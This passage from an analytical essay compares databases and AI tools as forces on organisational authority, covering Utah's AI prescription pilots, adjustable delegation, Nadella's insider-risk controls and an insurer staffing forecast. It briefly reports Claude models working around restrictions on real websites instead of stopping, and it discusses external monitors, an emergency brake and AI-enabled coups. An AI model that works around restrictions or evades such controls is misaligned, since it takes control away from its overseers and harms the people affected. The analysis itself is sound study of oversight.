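However, the reply makes predictive analytics the closest precedent, instead of ERP. Predictive analytics was associated with less authority for plant managers, whereas ERP was associated with more. The earlier record still supports an inference about AI tools, but the expected change may now be less authority for plant managers rather than more.

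Much then depends on who may act on the recommendation. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, describes two manufacturers that buy similar AI tools. One sends the recommendations to supervisors, who pass instructions down, while the other lets operators accept or override the recommendations themselves. Espinal Maya writes that the second firm does much better and that recent studies document this pattern. But the cited studies measure how much AI helps individual workers, and do not compare firms that assign authority differently. Only 14 of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's review deal directly with decision authority.

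### Abilities that change within months

Firms had decades to get used to databases, and a DBMS did roughly the same job from year to year, but AI tools can improve considerably between budgets. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the effect of AI that works alone depends on whether its knowledge matches a junior's or an expert's. A firm could start reorganising for AI at the junior level, and the tools could reach the expert level before it had finished.

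One answer is to make authority adjustable. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives the AI's recommendation a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives the rest to an independently validated method:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If the wholesaler's old rule would give a builder £5,000 of credit, the AI recommends £8,000, and α is 0.25, the builder gets £5,750. The firm raises α as evidence of reliability builds up and lowers it when the evidence worsens, without relying on the AI's stated confidence. In Dixon's simulations, this policy did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile, while a simpler rule of returning at once to the reference method did best when the AI was persistently poor.

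Many decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, are yes-or-no and can't be averaged. An organisation can still vary the share of cases that the tool decides or the share that a person checks. It also has to keep the reference method working, which means keeping people who know how to use it.

### A doctor's approval becomes a sample

Utah is adjusting authority in this way for a decision that the law had reserved for people. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state has approved a tool from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the three stages of review by doctors.

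| Stage | Who decides | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | The doctor | Approves each prescription before it goes out |
| A stage covering 500 patients | The tool | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the tool has issued them |
| After that | The tool | Reviews a sample every week |

The tool can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It does not prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

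Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the tool's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, doctors would stop up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, and would disagree with up to 20 of the next 500 after the patients had received them. Rare faults are harder to catch. A fault that affects one prescription in 200 has a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 100 patients, but only a 5% chance of not occurring among the first 600. The early stages are therefore a reasonable test for fairly common faults, provided the doctors recognise them and the company does not change the model afterwards.

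The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's case challenges an argument often made by people who doubt that AI will take over decisions. They argue that responsibility and law will keep humans involved because patients and courts want somebody to answer for a mistake.

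Doctors objected to an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. But the review of every renewal is temporary. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot, explains that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%.

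The argument from law still has some force. Utah's waivers are temporary and cover narrow tasks, and the state can cancel the Doctronic pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal requirements, so the acne tool may still need federal approval. Doctors also remain involved throughout, but the law can keep them involved without leaving the decision to them. A doctor who reads a weekly sample no longer decides what each patient gets. Eric Bressman, a physician quoted in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), described the Doctronic pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license".

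### Errors and the emergency brake

When an ordinary program goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argues that nobody can trace what current AI models do to particular training data or settings inside the model. Satya Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft, which sells AI to companies. He proposes that companies give a model an identity, limit its privileges, log its activity and contain the damage it can do, as they would with a powerful insider. Such an insider may make mistakes or be under someone else's control without being malicious.

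Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the proposal. The emergency brake would let an authorised person stop a model at any time, even mid-task. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* also lists tamper-proof logs, independent audits and the disclosure of security failures.

Nadella insists that the controls must be outside the model, since a firm that uses one model to monitor another may end up with "nested black boxes". A DBMS similarly protects a database by checking permissions outside the program that uses it. Such external controls are the best reply to the objection that AI differs from databases because it can act. Ford's computer was already preparing cheques in the 1980s, and the firm controlled it by limiting what it could do.

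Permissions work less well when the tool chooses its own steps. A firm that lets a tool write to customers has also permitted any bad letters the tool might write. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Being able to stop the tool helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. The wholesaler can release an order its tool held by mistake, but it can't take back a letter accusing the builder of fraud.

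Older systems were sometimes hard to correct too. The Dutch officials could only attach a note to a wrong entry. A firm that doesn't understand how an AI tool works internally can still study it by rerunning a case with one detail changed. Because AI decisions are harder to trace, firms need to do more testing before they hand a decision over, but the experience with databases is still relevant.

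### Staff who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A leader who can replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems escapes this check. They are writing about the seizure of state power, and the head of a firm has much less power and faces courts, customers and competitors. But suppose the head of an insurance company wants to delay valid claims until people give up. Hundreds of claims staff would have to go along with it, and some would object, resign or tell a journalist. If a tool handles the claims, one person may be able to delay them by changing its instructions.

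This difference may be essential in Hesse's sense, because staff resistance helped shape the effects databases had. The Athens plant corrected only its own records, Golden Triangle's divisions fought for years over what the shared accounts were for, and Oscar typed in false figures to protect his reserve. They could resist because the systems depended on people to enter data and act on the reports. If such resistance is one reason databases changed organisations only moderately, a tool that needs no staff could change them more.

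Leaders would still depend on the engineers and suppliers who run the tool, and any of them might refuse. The tool's makers could design it to reject unlawful instructions, and written instructions are better evidence than a hint in a meeting. But these safeguards work only if someone outside the leader's control can read the instructions and the log. Nadella's brake also requires someone independent of the leader. If the head of the company appoints the person who may use it, the brake protects the company from the model but doesn't protect customers from the head of the company.

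Refusal is not always admirable, of course, since it also protected a plant as wasteful as Athens.

### Expert systems as a rival precedent

The expert systems of the 1980s may be a better precedent than databases for tools that supply judgement. The expert system at Mutual Benefit Life moved judgement towards the front line, whereas programmed rules in the Dutch student grants office took it away from officials. Like databases, these cases do not settle which way such tools will shift judgement.

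The history of early expert systems is a warning that the changes AI tools bring may not last. In "Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?" (1995), Grandon Gill followed up the first wave of commercial systems and found that only about a third were still in active use. Firms had mostly abandoned the rest for managerial reasons, such as losing the developers or failing to win over users, rather than because the systems performed badly. AI tools avoid part of this problem because nobody has to write and update each rule by hand, but they still need users who accept them and someone to maintain them.

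The mortgage industry's first expert systems copied underwriters whose judgement nobody had checked. Language models may repeat this fault, because they also learn a great deal from what experts have written. Nolla's figure of 96% measures agreement with clinicians, not whether the patients' skin improved. An organisation that judges a tool by how closely it matches its staff will not discover the mistakes that the tool and the staff share.

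Nadella's comparison of a model to an insider is also an analogy, and the two differ in essential ways. A model isn't deterred by the threat of dismissal or the loss of a licence, as an employee might be. An employee also makes mistakes one case at a time, whereas a firm can run a thousand copies of a model that all make the same mistake. The comparison is a good guide to limiting access, which was its purpose, but a poor guide to how many people a firm will need.

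### A forecast for an insurer

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims staff and two layers of management, with 100 team leaders and ten senior managers under a head of claims. It receives 9,000 routine claims and 1,000 hard ones a day. A routine claim takes a twelfth of a person's day and a hard one takes a quarter. Staff refer half the hard claims to team leaders, and each referral takes a fifth of a team leader's day. The table shows forecasts for three ways of using AI, assuming the number of claims stays the same. The time savings are also assumptions, so comparing the three ways is more useful than relying on any single figure.

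| | Answers staff questions | Recommends, and staff may override | Decides centrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims staff | About 910 | 800 | 390 |
| Team leaders | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Management layers | Two | Two | Two, or one if spans double |
| Authority | Moves down to claims staff | Formally stays with staff, but real authority probably moves up | Moves to head office and whoever sets up the tool |
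| Premise it mainly rests on | AI lowers the same costs as databases | Cheap judgement has effects like those of predictive analytics | No difference cancels the inference |

**A tool that answers questions.** The assistant makes staff 10% faster and lets them settle 70% of the hard claims instead of half. Referrals fall from 500 a day to 300, so the insurer needs 60 team leaders. Each supervises about 15 people, but would have to supervise about 30 for the insurer to manage with a single layer of team leaders. Staff gain authority only if the insurer raises the sums they may approve. This is the safest forecast, because it resembles what happened with ERP and in the study of customer-support agents. The forecast would fail if head office started using the log of questions to score people.

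**A tool that recommends.** Suppose staff get through 25% more claims by starting from a recommendation, and again refer 300 hard claims a day. They also disagree with the tool on 10% of all claims, and a team leader spends about ten minutes approving each of these 1,000 overrides. That takes 20 team leaders on top of the 60 who handle referrals. The average span is still ten, so the chart looks like a slightly smaller version of the old one. The insurer would need only 60 team leaders if it let staff override without approval, but also if staff stopped overriding because getting approval was too much trouble, so the number of team leaders would not show which had happened.

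**A tool that decides.** Suppose the tool settles 8,000 routine claims a day by itself. People handle the other 2,000, which takes about 333 staff. Checking 5% of the tool's decisions takes another 17, if a check takes half as long as a routine claim. Hearing appeals against 2% of the decisions takes another 40, if an appeal takes as long as a hard claim. If the 390 staff still referred half the hard claims, the insurer would need 100 team leaders. It would do better to train specialists who settle 80% of hard claims themselves, which would reduce the number of team leaders to 40. Removing a layer of management would require each manager to supervise about 20 people, which is unlikely when the remaining claims are difficult.

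The insurer also has to decide whether this design is worth having. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the full cost of a person and an AI, including the risk of mistakes. Suppose a routine claim costs £15 in staff time and £3 in expected mistakes, or £18 in total. The tool costs £1 a claim to run, £10 in expected mistakes and £6 million a year in fixed costs. Over two million claims, the fixed costs come to £3 a claim, so the tool is cheaper at £14. An insurer with a quarter as many claims would pay £23 a claim for the tool and should keep its staff. The large insurer should also keep its staff if it counts the harm from mistakes twice as heavily, since the tool would then cost £24 a claim and a person £21. The paper also derives a flatter hierarchy from its model, but only on the condition that the firm can remove a layer without raising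 its costs, and a firm considering the change would still need to find out whether it can.

The third forecast is the least certain because every difference between databases and AI affects it. If the tool refused 800 claims a day, a law requiring a person to review every refusal would add about 67 staff, and a later waiver could remove them again. If the head of claims stopped the tool, handling the 8,000 routine claims a day would take about 667 people, and all 390 of the remaining staff already have work to do. Unless the insurer keeps people in reserve or can let claims wait, the head of claims will rarely be able to use the formal authority to stop the tool.
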